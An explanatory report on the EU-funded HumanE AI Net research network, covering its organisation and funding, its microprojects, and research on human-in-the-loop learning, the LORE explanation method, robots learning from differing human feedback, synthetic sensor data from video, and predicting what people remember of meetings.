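# HumanE AI Net's research agenda on human-in-the-loop learning, perception of people and human-AI collaboration

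## The network, its research areas and how the work was organised

HumanE AI Net was a European network of research centres, universities and companies that studied artificial intelligence (AI) as a way to strengthen human abilities. It ran from September 2020 to August 2024 with about €12 million from the European Union (EU). The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) coordinated it under Paul Lukowicz, head of the center's embedded intelligence department. In *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*, a closing summary on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, Lukowicz compares the AI the partners wanted to a "cognitive exoskeleton", with which people still do what they set out to do, but with more strength.

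The founders accepted that AI had made great progress in computer vision, speech recognition and machine learning, but thought it lacked the ability to work with people. At the launch, Lukowicz argued in *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020), a release on the German science news service idw, that society will accept AI only if people can follow its decisions, and that a system that understands how people see the world will make decisions they can follow. The second claim is more a hope than a finding, because a system might predict people very well and still be opaque to them. Much of the network's technical work concerns this problem.

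### From a planning grant to a network

The network grew out of a smaller project called HumanE AI (CORDIS number 820437). According to CORDIS's *Europe’s humane vision for artificial intelligence*, the earlier project had 35 partners from 17 countries, including four large industrial members. It was funded under FET Flagships, an EU scheme for very large, long-running research initiatives. The grant paid for planning and coordination, and the partners were to draft a research agenda and win scientific, industrial and political support for it. *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans by Understanding Us*, a page from the Portuguese partner INESC TEC, gives a budget of €999,250 and dates of 1 March 2019 to 30 April 2020. The University of Pisa gives the same budget but an end date of 29 February 2020, exactly twelve months after the start. The project therefore probably ran two months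 longer than planned.

The community's main product for this report is its 2019 research plan, *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019). James Crowley, of the French computer science institute Inria, was the lead author, and fourteen others contributed besides him and Lukowicz. The plan drew on workshops in Berlin, Brussels and The Hague and on two months of joint writing that autumn. The community had formed to launch a flagship, but the partners won their larger grant through an EU call for networks of AI excellence centres, according to ISIR, a robotics laboratory at Sorbonne University. Three other networks (AI4Media, ELISE and TAILOR) ran alongside theirs, and the four set up a joint doctoral academy.

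The network ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, according to the fact box in CORDIS's *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, the Polish version of the closing summary. The University of Bologna likewise lists a duration of 48 months. AIoDP's *HumanE-AI-Net*, a project page on a European AI platform, instead gives an end date of 31 August 2023. That date most likely goes back to the launch, when idw reported that the EU was funding the network "initially for three years". The idw release already put the funding at €12 million, and the final EU contribution was €11,996,875 out of a total cost of €12,135,769, so the fourth year seems to have brought no extra EU funding.

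The network started with 53 partners in 21 countries, according to its launch release, and DFKI's *HumanE AI Network* names the same number, including DFKI itself. Most are universities and public research institutes, but the list also includes Airbus, SAP, Philips, Thales, Volkswagen, the bank ING, the insurer Generali and the research arm of Telefónica. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric*, the official project record, lists a coordinator and 59 participants over the project's life, seven more organisations than DFKI's list. Six of the seven are linked third parties, which did part of the work through a partner without signing the grant agreement themselves. The other is an entry with a London address that has no counterpart on DFKI's list. CORDIS also marks two participants as having left, and their addresses match those of the Knowledge 4 All Foundation in Redhill and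 Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona.

The EU money averaged about €57,000 a year for each of the 53 partners over four years, perhaps enough for one junior researcher. The actual shares were uneven, but the small average helps to explain why the partners organised the research as they did.

### Five research areas

Crowley and Lukowicz start from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine shows intelligence by holding a typed conversation as well as a person could. They propose extending the test from text to human-level interaction with people, the physical world and other machines, through several senses and kinds of action. They derive five research areas from that goal. Two of them, the societal effects of AI and its legal and ethical basis, lie outside the technical core. Each of the other three starts from something that, according to the plan, AI systems could not yet do.

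The first research area is human-in-the-loop learning, reasoning and planning. According to the plan, an explanation at the end of a task comes too late for real cooperation. A system should report its progress as it works and accept high-level guidance from a person, who may know things about the world or their own wishes that are not in the data.

The second area, multimodal perception and modelling, aimed to let systems interpret people and their surroundings through several channels at once, such as images, sound and sensor readings. The plan covered recognising actions, modelling emotions, motives and social structure, and developing common sense that captures cause and effect and is grounded in physical reality.

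Research on human-AI interaction and collaboration aimed to help people work with AI systems, including service robots and smart environments, in ways that make people more capable and leave them in final control. Partners in such a collaboration pursue a common goal and understand each other's abilities and roles. In the plan, this third area depends on the other two, because human-level collaboration would require a single system that combines learning, reasoning, perception and interaction.

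The network kept these areas from the planning project. One partner, the Munich research institute fortiss, describes the network's work as five major streams, beginning with human-in-the-loop learning. Each technical area had its own work package, the term in EU projects for a block of work with its own goals and a lead partner. Neither the CORDIS project record nor the project pages of DFKI and ISIR identify a lead partner or lead scientist for any of the three technical work packages. ISIR lists Mohamed Chetouani, a professor at Sorbonne University, only as its local contact for the network. The author list of the 2019 research plan doesn't show who led the work packages either, because the plan predates the network and credits its contributors for the document as a whole.

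The partners later revised the plan, and the updated agenda includes narratives (accounts that link events by context and cause) and a hierarchical framework for collaboration between people and machines.

### The machine-learning terms behind the agenda

Most of the network's technical work uses a few standard methods, and they differ in what they ask of a person.

In supervised learning, the system receives examples labelled with the right answers. Someone might label ten thousand photographs by whether they show a cup. A training procedure then adjusts the system until its answers match the labels as closely as possible, and the researchers test it on photographs not used in training. The person who labelled the photographs usually has no further role.

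Reinforcement learning does without right answers. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and acts again. Over many rounds it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than early ones. In a computer game the score can serve as the reward. When a robot is learning to help somebody, the reward may have to come from that somebody, and people are far less consistent than a scoreboard.

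Active learning keeps a person involved throughout but reduces their effort, because they label only the examples that the system selects. If the system estimates a 98 per cent chance that one photograph shows a cup and a 51 per cent chance that another does, it will usually learn more from a label for the second.

Systems also differ in how they represent knowledge. Symbolic methods use explicit statements and rules. From "a cup is a container" and "containers can hold liquid", a program can derive that a cup can hold liquid, and a person can read each step and correct a faulty rule. But somebody usually has to supply the rules, and the world has many exceptions. Neural methods use networks of simple units joined by numerical weights, which are set by training on data. They cope much better with photographs and speech, but their knowledge is spread over many weights, and no single weight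 can be read as a statement about cups. The 2019 research plan proposed combining the two approaches in what it called hybrid representations, on the ground that symbols are closer to the way people reason.

### Microprojects

HumanE AI Net did most of its research in microprojects rather than the multi-year tasks common in EU research projects. Crowley and Lukowicz first described a microproject as a few researchers from several centres working together in one place for a limited time on a specific problem, tool or dataset. Each microproject had to produce something tangible, such as a paper, a dataset, a set of software tools or a demonstration. Each work package could set aside money for microprojects and award it through a light internal procedure, judging proposals on their quality and their contribution to the package's agenda. Microprojects could also span work packages or include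 outsiders. In ISIR's description, two to five partners worked together for one to six months.

The plan gave two reasons for this approach. First, small groups could take up a problem when it appeared, without waiting for the next multi-year funding cycle, which matters in a field that moves as fast as AI. Second, because funds were limited, the network should concentrate on gaps between its members' specialities, where no single centre was likely to do the work alone. Six months is long enough to build a prototype or run an experiment with volunteers, but too short to learn whether people still benefit from a system after a year of use.

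Alongside microprojects, the plan recommended a regularly updated road map, with test data and measurable targets for each ability, so that groups could try rival approaches to the same problem. These common tests would have made the results of short studies easier to combine, because without them each study would use its own measure of success.

One of ISIR's microprojects, with the Athena Research Center in Greece, dealt with a robot that learns from a person by reinforcement learning while the two share a task, such as sorting objects into boxes when each can reach only some of them. Some people give feedback only when the robot makes a mistake, while others praise it for correct actions. Silence from the first group means that the robot is acting correctly, but from the second it may mean the opposite, so a robot that interprets everyone's feedback the same way will misunderstand some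 people. The researchers planned to have the robot learn several models of how people give feedback and use them to tune its own learning during the interaction. They would first derive the best possible solution mathematically and then measure in simulation how close their method came to it. The problem was well defined and suited to a few months' work, though simulated people are much easier to model than real ones.

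Two more microprojects ran at the same laboratory. ISIR worked with Aalto University in Finland to model how individual users search a screen, so that software could rearrange its menus without forcing people to relearn them. It also worked with Örebro University in Sweden and SoftBank Robotics Europe, a company that is not on DFKI's list of partners, to study robots that offer information before anyone asks for it. A single microproject could produce several kinds of output. AI4Europe, the platform on which the network shared its results, lists three for a study of human-computer partnerships: a published paper on how younger and older adults view breakdowns in conversations with robots, a journal article under submission and a planned workshop discussion.

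The network presented the ideas and first results of its microprojects on its own website and on AI4Europe, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. In the network's first 18 months, from September 2020 to February 2022, a series of online events drew well over 1,000 participants, and most of the events were open to people outside the network. The network also hosted the 2021 Advanced Course on AI, a European summer course, for 60 students in Berlin and 50 online, and supplied more than half of the lectures.

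CORDIS lists this account under a reporting period ending in August 2023, but the text refers to a June 2022 seminar as a future event, so it describes the network less than halfway through its eventual duration. The closing summary mentions "an impressive number of publications" but gives no totals for the microprojects or their output. Among the practical results it highlights, one microproject built an augmented-reality system that shows pancreatic surgeons images of a tumour and the surrounding tissue through glasses they wear while operating, and another used large datasets to estimate air pollution without costly roadside sensors. Researchers also worked on tools against disinformation and on chatbots to help migrants deal with official paperwork. Beyond the microprojects, the network helped found a conference series on human-AI collaboration and began a handbook on the subject.

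## Learning and reasoning with a person in the loop

People can guide a learning system well only if they and the system describe the task in similar terms. Suppose a kitchen robot puts a wet glass on the edge of a shelf, and its owner objects because the glass might slip. If the robot has no representation of slipping, the owner can convey little more than disapproval. If it has one, it can apply the same objection to plates, bottles and the edge of the table. This is the best argument for HumanE AI Net's research on human-in-the-loop learning, and it applies even if neural networks are very capable, because they still need some way to take in what their users know.

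Based on this idea, Crowley and Lukowicz called for systems that keep their knowledge in a form people can also use, accept corrections while they work, and report how uncertain they are. They also expected human knowledge of concepts and causes to make learning more efficient and its results more reliable in new situations. An ordinary benchmark can test that expectation, but finding out whether people can guide a system requires experiments with people, which are slower and rarer.

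### Symbols, networks and stories

The 2019 research plan relied on hybrid representations to provide the common form. One of its examples is the logic tensor network, in which a neural network estimates how true a statement is on a scale from 0 to 1, and logical rules connect the estimates. In one common version, the truth of "if A, then B" is

min(1, 1 − a + b)

where a and b are the truth values of A and B. For illustration, say the network looks at a photograph and gives 0.9 to "this is a cup" but only 0.2 to "this is a container". The rule "every cup is a container" then scores 0.3 for that photograph, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the score. The system learns from the rule as well as from labelled pictures, and a person who disagrees with the rule can rewrite it and train the system again.

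Another approach uses knowledge graphs, which store facts as links, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Researchers convert each item into a list of numbers so that a neural network can use the facts and guess missing ones. Crowley and Lukowicz concede that the field had no agreed way to combine symbols with neural networks, and that proposals drew on anything from linear algebra to fuzzy logic. The plan therefore made combining them a goal but did not choose a method.

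The data and knowledge management group (DKM) at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute and project partner, contributed a microproject on integrating reasoning and learning and another on contextual default reasoning. A default is a rule, such as "birds fly", that holds unless there is reason to make an exception, and the context determines which exceptions matter. DKM names the two subjects but reports no results, so neither microproject is evidence yet that hybrids of reasoning and learning work.

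The plan's more unusual proposal was to use narratives. A list of events might record that a door opened at 14:02 and an alarm rang at 14:03. A narrative adds that a nurse opened the door to fetch medicine and forgot the code, which helps people predict or prevent the next alarm. In the 1970s, AI researchers had tried something similar with scripts, which outlined familiar situations such as a visit to a restaurant. To avoid the limits of that work, Crowley and Lukowicz wanted machines to generate scripts automatically. They asked how systems could learn from people's stories and explain themselves through stories, and how a person and a system could write and revise a story together. Joint revision is the hardest of these because a change to the story would have to change what the system does.

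The updated agenda put narratives at the centre of its shared representations. According to CORDIS, it also widened the idea of explainability to cover systems that people feel they understand and are comfortable trusting, beyond those that "only" meet a technical specification. This standard is risky because a fluent story can make someone comfortable with a wrong decision, and a test based on feelings would count that as a success. Researchers would also need to check that the causes in the story are the real causes of the decision.

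### Corrections with reasons and estimates of doubt

Most reinforcement learning reduces feedback to a number, which doesn't identify what was wrong. If any of eight features of a robot's action might explain a complaint, the robot would need answers to three well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find the cause, since each answer could at best halve the candidates. A person could identify the cause in one sentence with feedback of the kind "this is wrong because…", which the plan calls rich human feedback. The plan also mentions learning from imitation, from a person's voice, face and behaviour, and from questions the system asks.

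A reason helps only if the system can connect it to something it has learned. For reinforcement learning, the plan proposed that a system first learn a simplified, intelligible model of the possible situations and how one leads to another, then learn rewards over that model. A kitchen robot's model might include a situation in which the kettle is on and empty. When the owner objects that the kettle is empty, the robot can lower the reward for every action that leads to that situation, including actions it has never tried. A robot that attaches rewards to raw camera images would probably need many more corrections.

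When a system has several components, a correction also has to reach the right one. The plan's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which combined learned judgements of board positions with a search through possible moves. Crowley and Lukowicz thought such combinations depended too much on trial and error. They wanted a theory of how to build them, partly because people can trace a bad decision more easily when each component has a known function.

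Uncertainty estimates would help a system decide when to ask for help. One method switches off random parts of a neural network, repeats the prediction many times and treats the spread of the answers as a measure of doubt. Another, conformal prediction, uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction. In a hypothetical example, a robot forecasts how long chores will take, and its developers compare 99 past forecasts with the actual times. If the 90th smallest error is four minutes, a forecast of 20 minutes becomes a range of 16 to 24 minutes. As long as new chores resemble the old ones, such ranges will contain the actual time for at least 90 per cent of chores on average.

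The guarantee holds only on average, so the ranges could still be badly wrong for one unusual user. It also weakens when a system has several components. If two components each give ranges that contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, both ranges may be correct in as few as 80 per cent of cases. The plan called for methods that carry uncertainty through a whole system, which is harder than measuring it in a single model.

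### LORE, a method for explaining single decisions

LORE (local rule-based explanations) is a working tool that AI4Europe lists on the network's project page. It explains individual decisions by a "black box", a model whose workings people cannot see or follow. The method is older than the network. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for data in tables, such as loan applications with columns for age, job and income.

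LORE begins with the decision that needs explaining, such as a refused loan. It makes many copies of the application and alters them over ten rounds, swapping some values between copies and replacing others at random. It runs the altered copies through the black box and favours those with the highest scores. If x is the original application and z an altered copy, the score is

same(z) + (1 − d(x, z)) − copy(z)

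where same(z) is 1 if the black box gives z the same decision as x and 0 otherwise, d(x, z) is the distance between the two on a scale from 0 to 1, and copy(z) is 1 only if z is identical to x. High scores go to applications that are very similar to the original without being identical. LORE then repeats the procedure for copies that get the opposite decision. Half of the final sample therefore lies on each side of the line between refusal and approval.

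LORE next fits a small decision tree to this sample. Each branch is a series of conditions that leads to a decision. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, the black box refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's branch gives the rule: refuse if the applicant is 25 or younger, is a clerk and has an income of 900 or less. Four other branches end in approval, and LORE counts how many conditions the clerk fails in each. Two branches require only one change, either an income above 900 or a job in the category "other". The remaining two require two changes each, so LORE drops them.

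The applicant gets a reason and an idea of what to change, and the same output can help an auditor. In another example, based on data from COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk posed by criminal defendants, the rule for "high risk" includes the defendant's race.

The original method samples at random, so it could explain the same decision differently on different runs. It could also suggest changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. *Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems. The new version draws several samples, five by default, fits a tree to each and merges the trees into one. Users can also list features that must stay fixed. The paper acknowledges the network's grant among several others, so this version counts partly as the network's work.

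The team compared the new version of LORE with five other explanation methods on ten datasets. Its average rank was 2.19, where 1 is best, and the runner-up's was 3.12. The ranking combined four measures, including how faithfully the explanation matched the black box and how stable it was. LORE was slower than the popular methods LIME and SHAP. With one type of black box, it took about eight seconds per explanation on the COMPAS data, while LIME took 1.5 seconds and SHAP took 0.3. When features such as age, race and sex were held fixed on a dataset about adults' incomes, the average number of suggested alternatives fell from 2.9 to 1.8, and the number of changes each required rose from 1.3 to 2.2.

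The team notes that the artificial cases may combine values that rarely occur together, such as a very young age and an advanced education. LORE also assumes unlimited access to the black box. A larger gap, for the network's purposes, is that the experiments compared rules with models and involved no human participants. They therefore can't show that the tool increases analysts' trust in decision systems, as AI4Europe's *LORE* (2021) says it can. More trust would also be unwelcome if the black box were biased. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026), on a related method, adds that rules must be short and free of conflicting statements to be useful.

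LORE explains a decision after the fact and examines only the black box's inputs and outputs, whereas the plan proposed systems that reason over internal representations they share with people. An applicant who notices a bad rule can't use LORE to correct the model.

### Robots that learn from different teachers

The microproject by Sorbonne University and the Athena Research Center examined how people guide machines. Mehdi Khamassi was its contact at Sorbonne. ISIR says that people differ both in how they reward a robot and in whether they want it to take the initiative or wait for instructions.

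Some teachers respond only to a robot's right actions or only to its wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020), a survey, also describes people who respond to both and people who rarely respond. A small calculation shows how much a robot can learn when a teacher doesn't respond.

The numbers here are illustrative. Anna stays silent after 90 per cent of right actions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Ben does the reverse. Before any feedback, the robot's action is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the robot knows that Anna is teaching, the probability that the action was right, given silence, is

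(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

With Ben, the same silence gives a probability of 0.1. If the robot considers the two teachers equally likely, silence follows right and wrong actions equally often, so the robot learns nothing from it and the probability stays at 0.5.

Silence becomes informative once the robot has heard one spoken complaint, because the complaint helps it identify the teacher. Anna complains about 90 per cent of wrong actions and Ben about 10 per cent, so after a complaint the robot can be 90 per cent sure that the teacher is Anna. If the teacher is silent after the next action, there is then an 82 per cent chance that the action was right.

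*Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn* (2019) applies the same kind of reasoning. The robot treats the person's strategy as uncertain and infers it during the task, which worked better in a simulation than assuming one fixed strategy. *CHARM* (2025) uses people's characteristics to predict their teaching signals, which could give a robot a better starting guess than fifty-fifty. That guess would have to be easy to revise, since people with similar characteristics may teach very differently.

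Khamassi had already worked on the problem before the network began. He co-authored *Coping with the variability in humans reward during simulated human-robot interactions* (Dromnelle, Girard and colleagues, 2020), which combined two forms of reinforcement learning. Model-free learning keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, which takes little computation. Model-based learning also predicts where actions lead and plans ahead, which takes more. In the simulations, a person congratulated a robot for putting the right cubes in the right boxes, and in a harder version the order mattered too. The combination achieved the best performance with as little computation as model-free learning alone. It also coped with variable feedback, which affected each method on its own.

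These results predate the grant and come from simulated people, so they support the idea behind the microproject but don't test it. AI4Europe's *Coping with the variability of human feedback during interactive learning* states the microproject's aim but gives no results. Whether the method works with real teachers is still an open question.

### Built-in structure or more computation

In March 2019, eight months before the research plan, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton took the opposite view in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that use growing computing power later overtake those systems. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton favoured general methods of search and learning, but he did not reject all structure.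 Crowley and Lukowicz saw AlphaGo as evidence for combining well-understood components, while Sutton saw computer Go as evidence that search and learning beat human knowledge of the game.

Even if Sutton is right about performance, however, his examples don't show that people can guide the resulting systems, which is what the network's claim is about. A Go program can become stronger by dropping human concepts and also become harder for a human player to direct.

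Language models are the strongest evidence against the network's view. By 2026, anyone can type "this is wrong because…" into a chatbot and usually get a revised answer, without a purpose-built hybrid of logic and neural networks. The models can also write and interpret stories fluently. They acquired both abilities largely through training on huge amounts of text in which people had already written down their concepts and narratives, so if guidance requires only a common language, this training has provided one.

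The network's claim may still hold for what happens after the model replies. A correction in a chat usually leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it may not last beyond the conversation. A sensible answer also doesn't prove that the stated reason now governs the model's behaviour. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so people have fewer intermediate steps to correct.

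Erdem Bıyık, of the University of Southern California, wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robot models still need extensive expert demonstrations to specialise in a task. Bıyık's methods let non-experts adapt these models with plain language, ratings and comparisons. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) criticises existing methods for usually collecting only one kind of feedback. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues argue in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that the focus on massive, pre-collected datasets has overshadowed research on robots that learn through interaction. Mohamed Chetouani, the network's contact at Sorbonne, is a co-author, so the argument is partly the network's own community defending its field.

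Recent machine-found proofs in mathematics give some support to both sides. A neural model proposes a proof in a formal language, and a symbolic checker tests each step by fixed rules. When the checker rejects a proof, it can identify the faulty step, which is close to "this is wrong because…". But the model and the checker are separate programs, whereas the plan called for a shared representation within the system. Sutton's supporters could fairly compare the checker to the rules of Go, which define success without explaining how to achieve it. Most everyday tasks also lack such a checker; for example, no program can prove that a robot has loaded the dishwasher the way its owner likes.

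An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give the same people the same task with two systems, a general model that takes corrections in plain language and a hybrid in which each correction changes an explicit rule. Both systems would have equal data and computing power. The researchers would count the corrections needed to stop an error and check whether the fix carried over to the right cases, left other cases alone and still held a week later. Because Sutton's claim is about a trend, they would have to repeat the comparison with models of several sizes. If the hybrid's advantage shrank as the models grew, Sutton's argument would apply to guidance too. If the advantage persisted, especially for knowledge that only the user had, the network would have been right to ask for built-in structure.

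## Perceiving people from video, sound and sensors

A system can act on a person's advice only if it can tell what the advice refers to. If somebody in a kitchen glances at a pan and says "not that one", a robot needs to follow the glance to identify the pan. Crowley and Lukowicz argue that systems can't cooperate with people unless they perceive people's actions, attention, emotions and social signals and place them in context. A raised hand, for example, can be a greeting, a question or a request to stop.

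The 2019 research plan attributes the limits of computer perception to missing background knowledge. People can follow a noisy, half-hidden scene because they know from experience what usually happens in one. That knowledge is far too complex to write down, so the plan called for systems that acquire it automatically. The network's AI4Europe profile puts "understanding" humans at the centre of its core challenge. The original quotation marks are apt because most perception research deals with labelling or predicting behaviour, which is a narrower ability than understanding.

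### Situation models

According to the plan, existing programs recognised actions from characteristic movements and changes in the scene but did not take the larger task into account. Crowley and Lukowicz proposed modelling a manual task as a series of situations, where a situation is the combined state of all the objects involved. Each action changes the state of one or more objects, producing the next situation.

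Suppose someone is making an omelette. At first the egg is whole, the bowl is empty and the cloth hangs on its hook. Cracking the egg changes two of these states: the egg is now broken and the bowl has egg in it. A camera then sees a hand moving in small circles, but the person's arm hides what the hand is holding. The person could be whisking the egg or wiping the worktop. One standard way to combine the movement with the context is

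P(action | movement, situation) ∝ P(movement | action) × P(action | situation)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the movement is equally typical of whisking and wiping, but whisking is nine times as likely in this situation, the system can be 90 per cent sure that the person is whisking. If the movement looks twice as much like wiping, the figure drops to 82 per cent.

According to the plan, context would reduce both errors and computation, because the system can concentrate on the few objects and actions that make sense at each step. But context can also spread mistakes. If the system missed the egg going into the bowl, it would assign whisking a low probability and might misread the next few actions too.

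The number of possible situations also grows quickly with the number of objects. Ten objects with three states each can form 59,049 combinations. This number is manageable in a kitchen because most actions affect only one or two objects, so developers can describe each action by its effects without listing every combination.

Crowley and Lukowicz wanted to extend the idea to social behaviour using a network of social situations, each with typical verbal and nonverbal cues and the proper responses. A familiar interaction, such as greeting a colleague, would be a path through this network. The system would begin with simple, stereotypical situations, add new ones as it encountered them, and learn from people's reactions which behaviour was appropriate. In the plan's example, a health assistant should not recommend a walk just as the family sits down to dinner.

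Social situations are harder to model than making an omelette because a colleague's feeling of offence, unlike a broken egg, isn't directly visible to a camera. The plan proposed inferring awareness from gaze, head direction and posture, and emotion from cues such as heart rate, tone of voice and tiny facial movements. According to the plan, there were few results on recognising intentions and attitudes in real time outside the laboratory. Another weakness of learning from people's reactions is that polite people often hide their irritation.

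### The cost of labelled recordings

Researchers need labelled recordings to train and test such systems, and labelling is slow. The plan cites a report that very detailed annotation of 10 minutes of video can take as much as 10 hours. At that rate, 100 hours of recordings would take 6,000 hours to label, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Coarser labelling is faster, but it may leave out the subtle cues that the plan describes as important.

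Some problems with collecting data would remain even with more annotators. People may behave less naturally in front of a camera, and annotators can't list every interesting event in advance. A fixed recording also can't show how people would have reacted if a robot had done something else. The plan therefore proposed getting more data by converting existing online data, crowdsourcing with AI support, and asking users for labels as they go about their day.

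The network's research included work on wearable motion sensors, like those in a smartwatch. *Translating Videos into Synthetic Training Data for Wearable Sensor-Based Activity Recognition Systems* (Fortes Rey, Garewal and Lukowicz, 2021), which acknowledges the network's support, reports that all the motion-sensor datasets for recognising activities in one popular repository totalled less than 63 hours. About 38 of those hours covered simple activities such as walking, standing and cycling. A single video collection offered more than 1,800 hours across 700 activities.

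The team first recorded people doing general exercise movements, on video and with sensors on their wrists and ankles. They trained neural networks to predict the sensor readings from the positions of the body's joints in the video. They could then generate artificial sensor readings from other exercise videos, including clips from YouTube. A clip labelled "squat" produced sensor data with the same label. Finally, they trained an activity recogniser on the artificial data and tested it on real sensor data.

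The most successful version used only the overall size of the acceleration,

|a| = √(aₓ² + aᵧ² + a_z²)

where aₓ, aᵧ and a_z are the accelerations along the sensor's three axes. This number doesn't depend on which way the sensor is turned, which is hard to judge from a video. Recognisers trained on real data scored up to 90 per cent and those trained on artificial data up to 80 per cent. Artificial data from 12 people was worth about as much as real data from six. When the team added real data from one or two people to the artificial data, the gap almost disappeared for training groups of up to about ten people.

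The method did much worse with gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Recognisers trained only on artificial gyroscope data trailed those trained on real data by at least 30 per cent. A wrist may be only a few pixels wide in a video, so its rotation is hard to see. With ankle sensors alone, artificial data gave a score of about 40 per cent, partly because the camera doesn't capture the sensor's vibration when a foot hits the floor. Converted video therefore works best for large, regular movements, but the social signals in the plan are mostly small and irregular. *VSMP-IMU* (2026), which also generates sensor data from video, cites an earlier version of the team's method.

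Crowdsourcing complements this approach. As Fortes Rey and colleagues point out, even experts find raw sensor signals difficult to interpret, so online workers can't label them in large numbers. But they can label videos, and the conversion carries their labels over to the sensor data. Under the plan, AI would also find the parts of a recording that need attention and make different workers' labels more consistent.

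Asking users works best when they know the answer and the interruption is minor. A watch might display the question "Are you cooking?" and use the answer to label the last ten minutes of data, but it should not do so while the wearer is draining hot pasta. The plan called for systems that weigh the information they would gain against the distraction. Such questions are poorly suited to studying attention, because asking people whether they are concentrating interrupts their concentration.

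### What people remember of a meeting

Memory is even harder to observe than attention. In one of the network's microprojects, Catharine Oertel and Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft and Andras Lorincz of Eötvös Loránd University planned to study what people remember of online meetings. According to HumanE AI Net, they wanted to use the results to design conversational AI that helps teams work together better.

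The microproject's description names no paper. *Towards creating a conversational memory for long-term meeting support* (Tsfasman, Fenech and colleagues, 2022) follows the microproject's plan closely, and all three researchers are co-authors. It credits TU Delft's Design for Values institute with supporting the data collection but doesn't acknowledge the network's grant, so it is not a confirmed network publication.

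The team recruited 53 people in the UK, aged 18 to 76, and divided them into 15 groups. The members of each group started as strangers and met three times in moderated video calls to talk about the Covid-19 pandemic. After each session, participants described at least three moments they remembered, then found those moments in the recording and marked where each began and ended. This is better than asking outsiders to locate the moments, because several parts of a conversation may fit the same description.

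The researchers cut the recordings into five-second windows and sorted them into four levels by the share of the group that remembered them: none, under 30 per cent, 30 to 70 per cent, or over 70 per cent. They then tried to predict each window's level from who was speaking and where people were looking. Usable gaze data came from 40 people in 14 groups and covered about 23 hours.

More people spoke in the most memorable windows, and fewer looked at one another. Their gaze directions also varied less, which could mean they were attending to the same thing. But the largest number of people looking at any one person was also lower, so some of the apparent agreement may come from people looking away at the same time. The team suggests that people look away to think, but notes that they also do so when bored.

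The best model, a small neural network, identified the right level 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for chance. This figure overstates how well the model would do in new meetings. The team assigned windows to training and testing at random, and the average remembered moment lasted more than two minutes, or nearly 30 windows, so the model had usually trained on other windows from the same moments it was tested on. On groups it had not seen, its accuracy fell to 31 per cent.

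Tsfasman's doctoral thesis, *Towards predicting memory in multimodal group interactions* (2026), repeated the prediction with a stricter test that did not split any session between training and test data. Four types of model scored between 26 and 30 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for the baseline. The differences were statistically significant but too small to be useful in a meeting assistant. Even this test may slightly overstate the models' performance, because the training data could still include other sessions with the same group.

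*Introducing MeMo* (Tsfasman, Dudzik and colleagues, 2024), which describes the full dataset, found that people remembered the first and last thirds of a session better than the middle. Elapsed time alone might therefore rival gaze as a predictor of what people remember, and gaze would have to predict it better to justify tracking people's eyes.

The reasons people gave also suggest that gaze and speech activity miss much of what makes a moment memorable. Of 633 remembered moments, participants explained 250 by their own feelings or experiences, 186 by something about another participant, and 46 by facts about the world. A system that can't follow the conversation would have trouble telling these reasons apart. The study measured memory immediately after each session, so it doesn't show what people would remember a month later. It also didn't test an assistant that uses the predictions.

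The dataset may prove more valuable than the first predictions. Its cleaned version has 31 hours of conversation and 602 remembered moments, and Tsfasman and colleagues know of no earlier conversation dataset that includes participants' own memory reports. Sharing it takes time because the team has to remove medical details and bystanders who never agreed to appear.

### General models as a source of context

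Crowley and Lukowicz expected perception to need purpose-built models of situations. As of 2026, general multimodal models, which process images, sound and text together, can describe the steps in a clip of someone cooking and suggest what comes next. Like language models, they learned much of this background knowledge automatically in training, as the plan proposed, but without an explicit list of objects and states. They can also draft annotations for people to check, which could make the 10-hour figure obsolete for many kinds of label.

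Tests from 2025 found that social situations were harder for AI than physical ones. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared more than 350 image, video and language models with people's judgements of short clips. The vision models matched people well on features of the scene but poorly on social interaction. Language models given written captions did better on social interaction. On SIV-Bench, a set of questions about videos of social interactions, multimodal models were good at describing what was visible but weaker at inferring people's states and relationships. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

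A better reason to keep situation models is that some context isn't in any training data. A general model may have learned how people usually make omelettes, but not that this cook is allergic to milk or that the clean-looking bowl held raw chicken an hour ago. An explicit record of states would keep such facts available and let the cook correct them. The general model could keep a written record itself, but that record would also be a situation model.

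Researchers could test whether a purpose-built record of people's and objects' states helps perception by filming pairs of scenes in which the same movement means different things because of something that happened much earlier. They would give one general model the full recordings and an identical model the recordings plus the record. If both made equally few mistakes, even in homes and workplaces with unusual habits, the record would be unnecessary for perception.

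### Reading emotions

More data and better models would not help if outward signs don't reveal what people feel. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on faces in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*. They concluded that the way people express an emotion varies with the person, culture and situation, and that one expression can go with several emotions. For example, a scowl may mean anger or concentration.

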